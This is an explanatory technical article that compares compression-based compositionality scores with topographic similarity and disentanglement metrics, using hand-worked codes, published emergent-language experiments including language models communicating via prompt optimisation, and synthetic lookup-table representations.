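# Do compression-based compositionality scores agree with topographic similarity and disentanglement metrics?

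## The three families of measures and what agreement means

A language or representation is compositional when it expresses many meanings by combining a few reusable parts with a simple rule, so that the meaning of the whole follows from the parts and the rule. Machine-learning researchers look for this property in the activation vectors inside neural networks and in emergent languages, the codes that neural agents develop while learning to communicate in a game. Compositionality comes in degrees, and the scores for it fall into three families. Compression-based scores use description length, the number of bits needed to specify an object exactly. Topographic similarity correlates distances between messages with distances between meanings. Disentanglement scores measure how far each symbol or vector dimension carries only one factor.

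A set of nine objects contains every combination of three colours (red, green, blue) and three shapes (circle, square, triangle). In one code, the consonant b, d or g gives the colour and the vowel a, i or u gives the shape, so "di" means green square and "du" means green triangle. Anyone who learns what these six letters mean can read all nine words, including ones they have never seen. A second code assigns the same nine syllables to the objects at random. Every object still has its own name, but all nine names must be learnt separately, because knowing "di" doesn't help with "du". With 100 colours and 100 shapes, the first code needs 200 dictionary entries and the second needs 10,000.

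The notation here comes from *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2024; the 2025 conference version is titled *Towards a Formal Theory of Representational Compositionality*). The representation, Z, is the set of meanings or activation vectors to describe, one for each data point. W is the set of sentences, which are sequences of discrete symbols that describe the items of Z (papers on emergent language usually call these sequences messages). The semantics, f, maps each sentence to its item in Z. In the example, Z is the list of objects, W is the list of syllables, and f is a dictionary with either six entries or nine.

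### Description length

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and halts. A string of a million ones has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because a program that prints it is unlikely to be much shorter than the record itself. The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x given y as input. No algorithm computes K exactly, and a compressor gives only an upper bound. K also depends on the choice of programming language, but only up to a constant.

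In coding theory, if a sender and receiver share a probability distribution, an optimal code uses −log₂ p bits for an event with probability p. Identifying one of eight equally likely options therefore takes 3 bits.

Elmoznino and colleagues assume that the shortest program for a compositional representation has two stages. It writes down a sentence for each data point, then turns the sentences into vectors and patches the errors. Its total length is

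$$K(Z) = \min_{p_w,\,W,\,f}\; K(p_w) + K(W\mid p_w) + K(f) + K(Z\mid W,f)$$

The first term, K(p_w), is the cost of stating the language, meaning the probability distribution p_w over sentences. A language whose words occur independently of one another is cheaper to state than one in which each word depends on its neighbours. K(W|p_w) is the cost of the sentences themselves, given the language: the sum of −log₂ p_w(w) over all of them, so rare sentences cost more than common ones. K(f) is the size of the dictionary and grammar that turn sentences into meanings. K(Z|W,f) covers whatever f gets wrong. Activations are continuous and sentences are discrete, so f outputs the mean and spread of a normal distribution, and the further the true vector lies from that mean, the more correction bits it takes. (One has to round the vectors to finite precision first, since an exact real number would take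 infinitely many bits.)

The minimum runs over language, sentences and semantics jointly, so nobody gets to pick W here. W is whatever set of sentences compresses Z best. The compression score is then

$$C(Z) = \frac{K(Z)}{K(Z\mid W)} = \frac{K(p_w)+K(W\mid p_w)+K(f)+K(Z\mid W,f)}{K(f)+K(Z\mid W,f)}$$

Dividing through makes it easier to read:

$$C(Z) = 1 + \frac{K(p_w)+K(W\mid p_w)}{K(f)+K(Z\mid W,f)}$$

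The score is 1 plus the ratio of the bits used for sentences to the bits used for semantics and error correction. A representation can score low for several reasons. One that is the same vector every time needs almost no sentence bits, a smooth, continuous one leaves large errors, and an arbitrary one needs an enormous dictionary. With a vocabulary of V words and sentences M words long, a dictionary with a separate entry for every sentence has V^M entries, while one that gives each word its own fixed meaning grows in proportion to V.

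Other representations fall in between, with small groups of words acting together. The chunk size, q, is the number of neighbouring words that jointly determine one block of the representation, and the dictionary has V^q entries. When q = 1, each word acts alone. Elmoznino and colleagues confusingly call q "disentanglement", although a higher value means a less disentangled representation.

Often the sentences already exist, as when the agents in a game have settled on a code or when people have written captions. For a given language L with sentences W^L, the score becomes

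$$C^L(Z) = \frac{K(Z)}{K(Z\mid W^L)}$$

A program can ignore its input, so K(Z|W^L) cannot exceed K(Z) by more than a small constant. The score therefore has a minimum of about 1, which it reaches when the sentences do not shorten the description of Z.

The denominator still contains a program length that nobody can compute. Elmoznino and colleagues estimate it with prequential coding, which converts a learner's prediction errors into bits. In this setup, a sender must pass Z to a receiver who already has all the sentences, and both run identical copies of the same learning algorithm.

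1. The sender transmits the first item, z₁, in full.
2. Both sides train the learner on the pair (w₁, z₁). Given w₂, the trained learner assigns a probability to every possible value of z₂, and the sender transmits the true value at a cost of −log₂ of its probability.
3. Both sides retrain on the two pairs they now share, the sender transmits z₃ at the new price, and so on through all N items.
4. The sum of these costs is the prequential code length.

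With θᵢ for the learner's parameters after i pairs, the sum is

$$L_{preq} = \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} -\log_2 p_{\theta_i}(z_{i+1}\mid w_{i+1}) \;\geq\; K(f) + K(Z\mid W,f)$$

If each item's code length is plotted against the number of items already seen, the total code length is the area under the curve. If the curve falls steadily, the area below its final level estimates K(Z|W,f), the errors that remain after training, and the rest of the area under the curve estimates K(f). On this view, a simple semantics is one that a learner acquires from few examples.

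Suppose a learner of the names for the nine objects assumes that consonants stand for colours and vowels for shapes, one to one, but doesn't know which for which. Identifying the first object takes log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. If that object is a green square called "di", identifying the object called "da" then takes only 1 bit, because its colour is known and only two shapes remain. The total for all nine objects is log₂(3! × 3!) = 5.17 bits in any order, which is the number of bits needed to specify one of the 36 possible codes of this kind. For the shuffled code, a learner that assumes only that each syllable names a different object needs log₂(9!) = 18.47 bits. A single learner that gives the two kinds of code equal prior probability needs about one more bit for each.

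Because L_preq is an upper bound on the denominator, using it can underestimate C^L(Z) but not overestimate it when K(Z) is known exactly. The size of the error depends on the learner. Retraining after every item is also slow, so in practice Elmoznino and colleagues add data in chunks.

C(Z) is even harder to estimate because W itself is unknown. They sketch an estimator, a discrete auto-encoder (a network that encodes each vector as a short symbol sequence and reconstructs the vector from it), but leave building it to later work. They compute C(Z) only for synthetic data whose generating program they wrote.

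### Topographic similarity

The second family needs no programs. Take every pair of data points, measure how far apart the two sentences are and how far apart the two meanings are, and correlate the two lists:

$$\text{topographic similarity} = \operatorname{corr}\big(\{d_W(w_i,w_j)\}_{i<j},\;\{d_Z(z_i,z_j)\}_{i<j}\big)$$

In the consonant-and-vowel code, objects that share a colour or a shape have names that differ in one letter, and objects that share neither have names that differ in both. The two lists of distances therefore match, and their correlation is 1. Shuffling the syllables among the objects usually brings the correlation close to 0.

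The formula does not specify the two distance functions or the type of correlation, and these vary between papers. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, compare meanings by counting shared attribute values and messages by minimum edit distance (the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one message into the other). They report Spearman's correlation, which compares ranks. *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (2025) also uses Spearman's correlation, as does *From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025), a study of agents that forage together, where the meanings are the positions and scores of items. Elmoznino and colleagues, who call the measure topological similarity, use Pearson's correlation, which compares the distances themselves and is highest when they have a straight-line relation. Scores from different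 papers are therefore not automatically comparable.

Edit distance introduces another limitation, because the score then reflects whether similar meanings have similar forms but hardly depends on how the language produces that similarity. Chaabouni and colleagues point out that a language that concatenates symbols in a fixed order can have the same topographic similarity as one that mixes insertions and deletions on freely ordered symbols.

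### Disentanglement scores

For that reason, Chaabouni and colleagues proposed two scores that each measure one specific way of composing. Both use mutual information, I(x; y), the number of bits by which knowing x reduces uncertainty about y, and entropy, H(x), the uncertainty about x.

Positional disentanglement (posdis) works through the message one position at a time. For position j, write s_j for the symbol there, a₁ for the attribute about which s_j carries the most information, and a₂ for the runner-up. Then, for messages of length c_len,

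$$\text{posdis} = \frac{1}{c_{len}}\sum_{j=1}^{c_{len}} \frac{I(s_j; a_1^j) - I(s_j; a_2^j)}{H(s_j)}$$

The numerator is an information gap, which is large when a position carries information about only one attribute and zero when it is equally informative about two. Dividing by the entropy puts the result between 0 and 1, and positions whose symbol never varies are excluded. In the code for the nine objects, the first letter has entropy log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. All of this is information about colour and none is about shape, so the letter scores 1. The second letter also scores 1, because it carries information only about shape.

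Bag-of-symbols disentanglement (bosdis) replaces positions with counts. With n_j for the number of times symbol j occurs anywhere in a message, and c_voc for the size of the vocabulary,

$$\text{bosdis} = \frac{1}{c_{voc}}\sum_{j=1}^{c_{voc}} \frac{I(n_j; a_1^j) - I(n_j; a_2^j)}{H(n_j)}$$

Bosdis suits languages in which order doesn't affect meaning, as with "cats and dogs" and "dogs and cats". The consonant-and-vowel code also scores 1 on bosdis, because "d" means green wherever it appears. If an agent wrote the two letters in random order, its bosdis would stay at 1 but its posdis would fall to 0.

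The formula for posdis does not require messages to have exactly as many symbols as there are attributes. One of the hand-made languages in Chaabouni and colleagues uses three symbols for two attributes and still has a posdis of 1, because each position is informative about a single attribute. The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) repeats a claim that posdis assumes the two numbers are equal, which is fair as a description of the ideal case only.

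These scores reward a fairly narrow property, which *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality* (2020) calls naïve compositionality, meaning the absence of interdependence among symbols. The paper notes that a naïvely compositional language will maximise posdis. A language scores lower if it has idioms, agreement or anything else that makes one word's meaning depend on another's. Chaabouni and colleagues concede that natural languages go beyond juxtaposing context-independent symbols, but defend the scores as adequate for the simple games that agents currently play.

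Both formulas adapt an older idea about vectors, the information gap of Chen and colleagues (2018), usually called the mutual information gap (MIG). It starts from the attributes. For each of A attributes a_k, find the dimension of the vector that is most informative about it, z₁, and the runner-up, z₂:

$$\text{MIG} = \frac{1}{A}\sum_{k=1}^{A} \frac{I(z_1^k; a_k) - I(z_2^k; a_k)}{H(a_k)}$$

The MIG looks like posdis with the roles of positions and attributes swapped. Posdis falls when one position carries two attributes, but not when one attribute is spread over several positions. The MIG does fall when two dimensions share one attribute, but it may not fall when one dimension carries two attributes. This difference does not appear in a code with one position per attribute.

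### What each score needs

The families differ in what an experimenter must have in hand before computing anything, and this limits where a side-by-side comparison is even possible.

| Score | Inputs | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| C(Z) | Z only, plus a search over all languages and semantics | about 1 upwards, no ceiling |
| C^L(Z) | Z, the sentences, and a learner or description language | about 1 upwards, no ceiling |
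| Topographic similarity | Z, the sentences, and a distance function for each | −1 to 1 |
| Posdis, bosdis | the messages and labelled attributes | 0 to 1 |
| MIG | the vectors, labelled factors, and a way to estimate mutual information for continuous values | 0 to 1 |

Labelled attributes are the hardest input to obtain. In a game with coloured shapes, the experimenter has already written the attributes down. But nobody has the full list for the hidden layer of an image classifier or the embedding of a caption, and posdis is undefined without one. Topographic similarity needs only a distance, though choosing the distance amounts to deciding in advance which meanings are close. C(Z) needs the least input but is the hardest to compute.

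### Agreement on order and agreement on values

Two scores agree on ordering if they put representations in the same order. Rank correlation over a collection of representations measures this agreement. If the collection contains only two kinds of language, two unrelated scores would agree half the time by chance. The published comparison of agents trained with and without iterated learning (a regime of periodic resets and relearning) is a test of this kind. A sweep over many settings is a much harder test.

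Agreement on values is a stronger requirement, and scores from different families can't meet it literally because C(Z) has no upper limit and the other scores stop at 1. We can still ask the weaker question of whether a code with no structure falls at the bottom of every scale and a flawless code at the top. Elmoznino and colleagues argue that C^L(Z) has an advantage here, because a value of 1 means that the mapping from sentences to meanings is entirely arbitrary, whereas topographic similarity is at best a relative measure.

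A recent experiment provides a code on which the fixed points disagree sharply. In *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya, 2026), two language models communicated about objects made of four letters, each with eight possible values, using twelve-symbol messages and an alphabet of two symbols. The natural solution gives each letter its own block of three positions, since three binary symbols make eight codewords. By any ordinary standard, that code is perfectly compositional. The scores below were calculated from the definitions over all 4,096 objects and are not results from the paper.

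Each position depends on only one letter, so posdis is 1. Topographic similarity, the Pearson correlation between the number of letters that differ and the number of symbols that differ, is about 0.65. It falls below 1 because the codewords for two different letters may differ in one, two or three symbols, while the letters always count as one difference. Bosdis measures the gap between the two letters that a symbol's count is most informative about, and it is 0 because the count over the whole message is equally informative about all four. With positions as dimensions, the MIG is also 0, since three positions tie as the most informative about each letter. Description length agrees with posdis, because the semantics fits into four tables of eight entries, 32 in all, where an arbitrary code would need 4,096.

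A low score may therefore reflect a mismatch between the code's format and the format the score assumes, and a reader who sees only the bosdis of 0 would draw the wrong conclusion. The mismatch need not change how the codes rank, provided they all have the same format. Dividing each score by what a perfect code of that format would obtain partly corrects the values, but this does not work when the maximum score for the format is 0.

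### Comparisons already in print

Elmoznino and colleagues compare description length with topographic similarity on synthetic representations, emergent languages and image captions in several natural languages. They compute no other competing measure, so their results don't show whether description length agrees with disentanglement scores.

Chaabouni and colleagues compared topographic similarity, posdis and bosdis across the languages of all their successful runs. The Spearman correlations were 0.08 between topographic similarity and posdis, 0.38 between topographic similarity and bosdis, and 0.31 between posdis and bosdis. All three are statistically significant, which they call reassuring, but small. At 0.08, one ranking accounts for less than 1% of the variance in the other, so for practical purposes topographic similarity and posdis order the languages independently. Even the 0.38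 may overstate agreement, because topographic similarity and bosdis both fall as the number of available messages grows, and pooling runs with different message spaces adds that shared trend to the correlation.

A short search of preprints up to September 2026 found no study that computes both description length and either posdis or bosdis on the same data, though the search was far from exhaustive and such a study may well exist. Several papers come close. *The Grammar of Emergent Languages* (van der Wal, de Boer and colleagues, 2020) applies automatic grammar induction to agents' messages, which bears on the structure of W more than on the mapping from W to Z. *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) tracks how far the messages of language-model agents drift from English by their perplexity, a measure of how badly an English model predicts them. Perplexity reflects code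 length, but again for the sentences rather than the mapping. *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* reports the entropy in bits of each language's inventory of morphemes (minimal pairings of form and meaning) alongside topographic similarity, and finds no obvious correlation between topographic similarity and the average size of a morpheme's meaning. *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication* (2020) defines posdis and bosdis alongside a test of how accurately a trained receiver decodes unseen messages.

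The most useful indirect evidence comes from an experiment on learning speed. Chaabouni and colleagues took agents whose languages generalised well, froze the senders, trained new receivers from scratch and recorded the area under the curve of training accuracy against time. Prequential code length is also an area under a learning curve, but for a curve of bits against data points rather than accuracy against training passes, so a language that is quick to learn should tend to have a short code length. In their main setting (two attributes of 100 values each, messages of three symbols), when the new receiver had the same architecture as the original, learning speed correlated at 0.87 with posdis, 0.85 with bosdis and 0.87 with topographic similarity. When the new receiver was a plain feed-forward network, the correlations dropped to 0.35, 0.33 and 0.35.

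If those figures also hold for bits, description length should rank such languages much as posdis and bosdis do for one learner, but agree with them only loosely for another. The inference is shaky because the sample contains only languages that already generalise. *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality* takes the opposite view of learning speed.

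## Four small codes scored by hand

With a few dozen meanings, anyone can calculate the scores by hand and see exactly where they part. Take 49 meanings, each a pair (a, b) of attributes with seven values, 0 to 6. Every message has two symbols. The four codes are:

- **Positional code.** The message is (a, b), with the same seven symbols in both positions.
- **Free-order code.** Seven words name the values of a, and seven other words name the values of b. The sender uses one of each and puts either first, equally often.
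- **Modular code.** The message is (a + b, a − b), where both results are remainders after division by 7. The meaning (3, 5) becomes (1, 5), because 8 leaves a remainder of 1 and −2 leaves 5.
- **Random codebook.** A shuffle assigns the 49 possible messages to the 49 meanings.

The scores for these codes are calculated from the definitions, not taken from published results. Description length here is the number of bits needed to pick out the semantics f from all the alternatives of the same kind. It excludes the fixed length of the program that reads the table.

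The 49 meanings form 49 × 48 / 2 = 1,176 distinct pairs. Each meaning has 12 neighbours that differ from it in one attribute and 36 that differ in both, so 294 pairs are at Hamming distance 1 (the number of places in which two sequences differ) and 882 are at distance 2. Two different messages are also at distance 1 or 2. Because both lists of distances contain only two values, Pearson's and Spearman's correlations are equal. Edit distance would give the same correlations, since it equals Hamming distance for two-symbol messages.

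Three of the codes use all 49 messages that seven symbols allow, so they also have 294 pairs of messages at distance 1. Write k for the number of pairs that are at distance 1 in both lists. For these three codes, the correlation simplifies to

$$\text{topographic similarity} = \frac{k - 73.5}{220.5}$$

### The positional code

Changing one attribute changes one symbol, so k = 294 and topographic similarity is 1. The first symbol has an entropy of log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits, all of which is information about a. The second symbol carries the same amount of information about b. Posdis is therefore 1, and so is the mutual information gap (MIG) when the two positions are treated as dimensions.

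Bosdis, however, is 0. A message that contains a single 3 may mean a = 3 or b = 3. The count of any symbol carries 0.35 bits about a and the same amount about b, so the gap between them is 0. Replacing the digits in the second position with the letters A to G ties each symbol to one attribute. Its count then carries no information about the other attribute, and bosdis rises from 0 to 1, its full range. The other scores don't change.

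This matters in practice because agents in communication games usually use one vocabulary for all positions, as in the experiments of Chaabouni and colleagues. It may partly explain why posdis and bosdis correlated only weakly across the languages in those experiments, although none was close to a perfect positional code.

The semantics consists of two tables, one for each position, that each match seven symbols to seven values. There are 7! = 5,040 ways to fill in each table, so the pair takes 2 × log₂ 5,040 = 24.6 bits. Specifying which position goes with which attribute would take one more bit. *Improving Compositional Generalization Using Iterated Learning and Simplicial Embeddings* (2023) includes that choice when it counts (v!)^m × m! compositional mappings for m attributes with v values each.

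### The free-order code

Two messages in opposite orders always differ in both positions, because no word for a is also a word for b. Only half of the comparisons between neighbouring meanings involve the same order, and only those have a message distance of 1. So a quarter of the meaning distances are 1, an eighth of the message distances are 1, and every short message distance goes with a short meaning distance. The correlation is

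$$\frac{\frac18 - \frac14\cdot\frac18}{\sqrt{\frac14\cdot\frac34\cdot\frac18\cdot\frac78}} = \sqrt{\tfrac37} \approx 0.65$$

(If the sender tossed a coin once for each meaning and kept to that order, the score would vary from one such code to another by about 0.02.)

The first symbol carries 1.40 bits about a and 1.40 bits about b, so posdis is 0. MIG is also 0, because both positions are equally informative about each attribute. Bosdis is 1.

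A receiver needs a dictionary that matches 14 words to 14 attribute values, which takes log₂ 14! = 36.3 bits. That is 11.7 bits more than the positional code needs. The extra bits specify which seven of the 14 words name values of a, which position would otherwise reveal. The random order adds nothing to this total, because the semantics maps messages to meanings and a receiver can ignore order. In the decomposition of Elmoznino and colleagues, the choice of order adds to the description length of the sentences.

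Chaabouni and colleagues constructed three miniature languages for 16 meanings (two attributes with four values each) and scored them on topographic similarity, posdis (which depends on symbol order) and bosdis (which depends only on symbol counts). Two of the languages have the same topographic similarity, 0.75, but one has a posdis of 0.79 and a bosdis of 0.13, and the other has a posdis of 0.43 and a bosdis of 1. The paper gives no description lengths, but the mappings are short enough to calculate them by hand. In the first language, the first symbol gives one attribute and the last symbol gives the other, with two exceptions, and describing this takes roughly 17 bits. The second needs a dictionary of eight words, or 15.3 bits. An arbitrary codebook for 16 meanings would take 44 bits. By both description length and topographic similarity, the two languages are about equally structured,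 while posdis and bosdis rank them in opposite orders.

### The modular code

*Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality* introduced this code, with 31 values per attribute, as an example of a language that is not naïvely compositional. A receiver can still decode it perfectly. Modulo 7, the sum of the two symbols is 2a and their difference is 2b. Because 7 is odd, the receiver can halve each by multiplying by 4, so a = 4(s₁ + s₂) and b = 4(s₁ − s₂).

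If two meanings differ only in a or only in b, both the sum and the difference change. No pair of neighbouring meanings has neighbouring messages, so k = 0 and topographic similarity is −73.5 / 220.5 = −1/3. No one-to-one code that uses all 49 messages can score lower.

Both disentanglement scores are 0, as is the MIG. For any value of a, the seven values of b produce all seven possible first symbols, so neither symbol on its own carries information about either attribute. Symbol counts carry 0.11 bits about a, but they carry the same amount about b.

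The number of bits needed to describe f depends on the description language. If the language has modular arithmetic built in, f is a formula with four coefficients, each from 0 to 6, and takes 4 × log₂ 7 = 11.2 bits. If the language can only list messages with their meanings, f is one of 49! possible lists and takes log₂ 49! = 208.6 bits. These bit counts don't measure whether a neural network would discover the formula from examples.

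The negative correlation is largely an effect of having few values. For an odd number n of values per attribute, the same calculation gives −2/(n − 1), which is −1/12 for 25 values and −1/15 for 31. When attributes have many values, the modular code's topographic similarity is therefore near zero, as it would be for a code with no structure. *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication* scored a code of this form with 25 colours and 25 shapes, and found low topographic similarity, posdis and bosdis, as it did for random and holistic codes. Of the seven metrics in that comparison, only tree reconstruction error, which measures how well a model can rebuild the messages from one learned vector per attribute value, gave the modular code a good score.

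### The random codebook

Over all shuffles, a pair of neighbouring meanings has a one-in-four chance of receiving neighbouring messages, so k averages 73.5 and topographic similarity averages exactly 0, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The modular code's topographic similarity of −1/3 is about eleven standard deviations below that average.

Posdis averages above 0 for random codebooks, because the information gap is never negative and chance makes a symbol slightly more informative about one attribute than another. In a random codebook of this size, each symbol carries 0.67 bits about each attribute by chance, nearly a quarter of its entropy. Most of this cancels when the gap is computed, leaving roughly 0.05 for posdis and the MIG and roughly 0.07 for bosdis, by a normal approximation. The random codebook therefore scores above the free-order code on posdis and above the positional code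 on bosdis.

A codebook takes 208.6 bits, and very few codebooks have a shorter description. Short programs are so scarce that, in any given description language, fewer than one codebook in 1,000 can be more than 10 bits shorter. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025) instead spells out one string for every item in a random encoding but only one for every attribute value in a compositional encoding. For 49 meanings, that method gives 275 bits for the random code and 39 for the compositional code. These totals are higher, but the random code is still about seven times as long.

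### The scores together

| Code | Topographic similarity | Posdis | Bosdis | MIG | Bits for the semantics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positional, shared alphabet | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 24.6 |
| Positional, separate alphabets | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 24.6 |
| Free order, 14 words | 0.65 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 36.3 |
| Modular | −0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11.2 with modular arithmetic, 208.6 without |
| Random codebook (average) | 0 | about 0.05 | about 0.07 | about 0.05 | 208.6 |

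Topographic similarity and description length rank the codes in the same order, except for the modular code. It has the shortest description in the table, at 11.2 bits, but the lowest topographic similarity, lower even than the random codebook's.

However, the modular code ranks first partly because of how the bits are counted. Its 11.2 bits are enough only if symbols and attribute values are already numbered from 0 to 6. The positional code's 24.6 bits don't depend on a numbering, because they allow any symbol to stand for any value. If the numbering is given, the positional code is also a formula with four coefficients (1, 0, 0 and 1) and takes the same 11.2 bits. If it isn't, the modular code needs a numbering for its symbols and another for each attribute, which add 36.9 bits and bring its total to about 48. It then ranks behind the positional and free-order codes, which seems fairer.

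The comparison with the random codebook is more robust. The modular code takes 11 or 48 bits, depending on the accounting, and the random codebook takes 209, so description length and topographic similarity rank the two codes in opposite orders either way. The disagreement goes away only if the description language has no arithmetic. *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (2026) defines K relative to one fixed universal machine. Using another machine could shift K by up to a constant, which hardly matters for a large data set. But the semantics here take only 11 to 209 bits, and the program that defines modular arithmetic could be as long as the differences in the table.

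*Improving Compositional Generalization Using Iterated Learning and Simplicial Embeddings* offers a proof that compositional mappings are much simpler than typical non-compositional ones, and *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) restates it in terms of upper bounds. The result concerns *typical* mappings, and the modular code is a very unusual one, so it isn't a counterexample. But it does show that the converse fails, because a code can have a short description without each symbol standing for one attribute value.

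Computing the compression score C^L(Z) from these bit counts requires K(Z), which depends on the data set. If Z lists each of the 49 meanings once in an arbitrary order, K(Z) is 208.6 bits. The positional code then scores 8.5, the free-order code 5.7 and the random codebook 1, while the modular code scores 18.6 or 1. If Z instead contains 1,000 random draws from the 49 meanings, K(Z) rises to about 5,615 bits, but the dictionaries stay the same size. The positional code then scores 228 and the random codebook 27. The codes keep the same order, but a score of 1 marks an arbitrary mapping only if meanings rarely repeat.

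### Place-value codes between language models

Anand and colleagues found language models using something close to the modular code in the second of their two games. A sender (GLM-5) saw an object and sent a short message, and a receiver (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) had to pick that object from a list. Both models' weights stayed fixed. The only feedback after each round was whether the pick was right, and a separate optimiser for each model used the results to rewrite its prompt. By default, both optimisers used Claude Opus 4.8 to propose the new wording.

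The first game is the one described earlier, with exactly enough room for a positional code. In the second game, an object has three letters with six possible values each, and a message has eight binary symbols, so there are 216 objects and 256 messages. A positional code doesn't fit, because each letter would need its own block of three symbols, or nine in all. Eight symbols are enough for a place-value code, in which the sender treats the letters as the digits of a base-6 number and writes that number in binary. For example, an object with the digits 3, 5 and 4 has the value 3 × 36 + 5 × 6 + 4 = 142, which is 10001110 in binary.

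Anand and colleagues measure topographic similarity as the Spearman correlation between the number of letters that differ and the edit distance between messages. A perfect positional code in the first game scores 0.497, lower than the 0.65 given earlier, which was calculated with Pearson's correlation and the number of differing symbols. A perfect place-value code in the second game scores 0.183, with a posdis of 0.329. In this code, changing one letter can alter symbols anywhere in the message. In the most extreme case, all eight symbols change, because the digits 3, 3, 1 give 127 (01111111 in binary) and the digits 3, 3, 2 give 128 (10000000).

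To allow for this, they divide each code's topographic similarity by that of a perfect code on the same objects, and they never compare values across the two games. The positional code that emerged in the first game had a topographic similarity of 0.472, which is 95% of the maximum of 0.498. Its posdis was 0.853, and the sender used its usual block for a letter 95% of the time. The receiver identified 91% of unseen objects from its optimised prompt alone, compared with the 59% it would get by matching repeated letters without knowing the code.

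The second game also had a measure of rule fit, the share of objects whose messages agree with a single base-6 rule. The sender settled on such a rule in four of seven attempts, with an average fit of 0.94. In the other three, the fit averaged 0.06. Success also depended heavily on the receiver's optimiser. With Claude Opus 4.8 proposing the prompts, one of ten runs learned the whole rule and reached 88% accuracy on unseen objects, while the other nine averaged 14% (chance is 5%). With GPT-5.6 Sol, all four runs succeeded, averaging 87%. The success rates are very uncertain because there were few runs and nearly all used the same pair of models. The runs do show that a code whose perfect form has a topographic similarity of 0.183 can generalise to objects that neither model has seen.

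The two games compare quite differently by description length. Anand and colleagues count 5,760 possible place-value rules by multiplying 720 ways to assign digits to letters by eight ways to read the strings. Choosing one rule takes log₂ 5,760 = 12.5 bits, while an arbitrary codebook for 216 objects would take about 1,369 bits. The positional code in the first game used one table of eight blocks for all four letters, which takes log₂ 8! = 15.3 bits. If base conversion adds no bits, the two codes are about equally simple, although one has well under half the topographic similarity of the other.

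The simulations of rule identification are consistent with needing 12.5 bits to pick one rule from 5,760 candidates. One correctly decoded message cut the candidates to a median of 36, two cut them to 2, and three left a single rule in 69% of the draws. Since one of 216 objects can convey at most 7.75 bits, no receiver could expect to identify the rule from fewer than two messages. But this assumes the receiver has already identified the code as a place-value code. In the partly successful run whose prompt the paper prints, the receiver was still trying to read the message as three separate blocks.

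The same requirement limits the normalisation, because dividing by a perfect code's score works only after someone has guessed what kind of code to expect. The result is of little use for judging other kinds of code. If the modular code were the standard for the 49 meanings, it would score 1 and the positional code would score −3.

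## Synthetic representations built from lookup tables and grammars

Codes for 49 meanings are small enough to score by hand, but they differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to see how a score responds to any one property. Elmoznino and colleagues varied one property at a time, holding the others fixed, in artificial representations generated by programs they had written. Because they knew each program, they could add up the terms of C(Z) instead of estimating them, and they plotted the result beside topographic similarity.

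### The lookup-table generator

The simpler of their two generators turns random sentences into vectors by looking up each word in a table:

1. Give each of the V words in the vocabulary its own vector of D/M random numbers, where D is the length of a finished vector and M is the number of words in a sentence. The numbers follow a standard normal distribution on a grid with a spacing of 0.01.
2. Write N sentences of M words, choosing every word at random with equal probability.
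3. Replace each word with its vector and join the vectors in order, which gives D numbers per sentence.
4. Add a small random error to every number.

The default settings are 1,000 sentences of 16 words, a vocabulary of 10, vectors of 64 numbers, errors with a standard deviation of 0.01, and a chunk size, q, of 1. Each word then controls four numbers, and the whole table holds 40. With a larger q, the table has V^q entries of qD/M numbers each, where V is the vocabulary size, D is the vector length and M is the sentence length.

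Elmoznino and colleagues then varied one setting at a time. Sentence length ranged from 1 to 64 words, vocabulary size from 2 to 100, dimensionality from 16 to 160 and chunk size from 1 to 16. They ran each setting with ten random seeds.

### How the two scores moved

Both scores fell as the chunk size grew. Elmoznino and colleagues expected this, because words whose meaning depends on their neighbours behave like idioms.

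As sentence length increased, C(Z) rose and topographic similarity fell. Elmoznino and colleagues favor the C(Z) result, arguing that nobody would call a one-word sentence compositional and that a fixed-size vector is more compositional the more parts it divides into.

The scores also moved in opposite directions as the dimensionality of the word vectors increased, with C(Z) falling and topographic similarity rising. Elmoznino and colleagues expected compositionality to fall because longer vectors make the representation more expressive, but the extra content comes from the individual words and not from combining them.

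They report that as vocabulary size increased, C(Z) rose sharply at first and then fell steadily, while topographic similarity fell from the start. They had expected C(Z) to peak, because a language with one word can express nothing, and a language with a huge vocabulary and short sentences gets its expressive power from the size of its dictionary.

### Counting the bits

The numerical scores in the rest of this section are calculated from the published formulas and settings, but Elmoznino and colleagues do not report these scores themselves.

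As C(Z) is 1 plus the ratio of sentence bits to semantics and error bits, the lookup-table score is

$$C(Z) - 1 = \frac{NM\log_2 V + \log_2 V + \log_2 M}{8.69\,V^q\,\frac{qD}{M} + 2.02\,ND}$$

The numerator is the number of bits needed to encode the sentences, plus a few bits for the vocabulary size and sentence length. The first term in the denominator is the number of bits needed to encode the table. A number from a standard normal distribution takes 8.69 bits on average at a precision of 0.01. The second term is the number of bits needed to encode the noise. The noise has a standard deviation equal to the grid spacing, so each error is usually 0, 1 or 2 grid steps and takes 2.02 bits on average.

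In the default case, the 16,000 words take log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits each, or 53,151 bits in total, and specifying the language adds 7 bits. The table takes 40 × 8.69 = 348 bits. If we leave out the noise, C(Z) is 1 + 53,158/348, or about 154.

The formula also reproduces the direction of most reported effects. Lengthening sentences from one word to 64 raises the sentence bits from 3,325 to 212,613 and shrinks the table from 5,562 bits to 87, because each word controls fewer numbers. Without noise, this raises the score from 1.6 to 2,447. Raising the dimensionality from 16 to 160 makes the table ten times as long without changing the sentence bits, so the score drops from 613 to 62.

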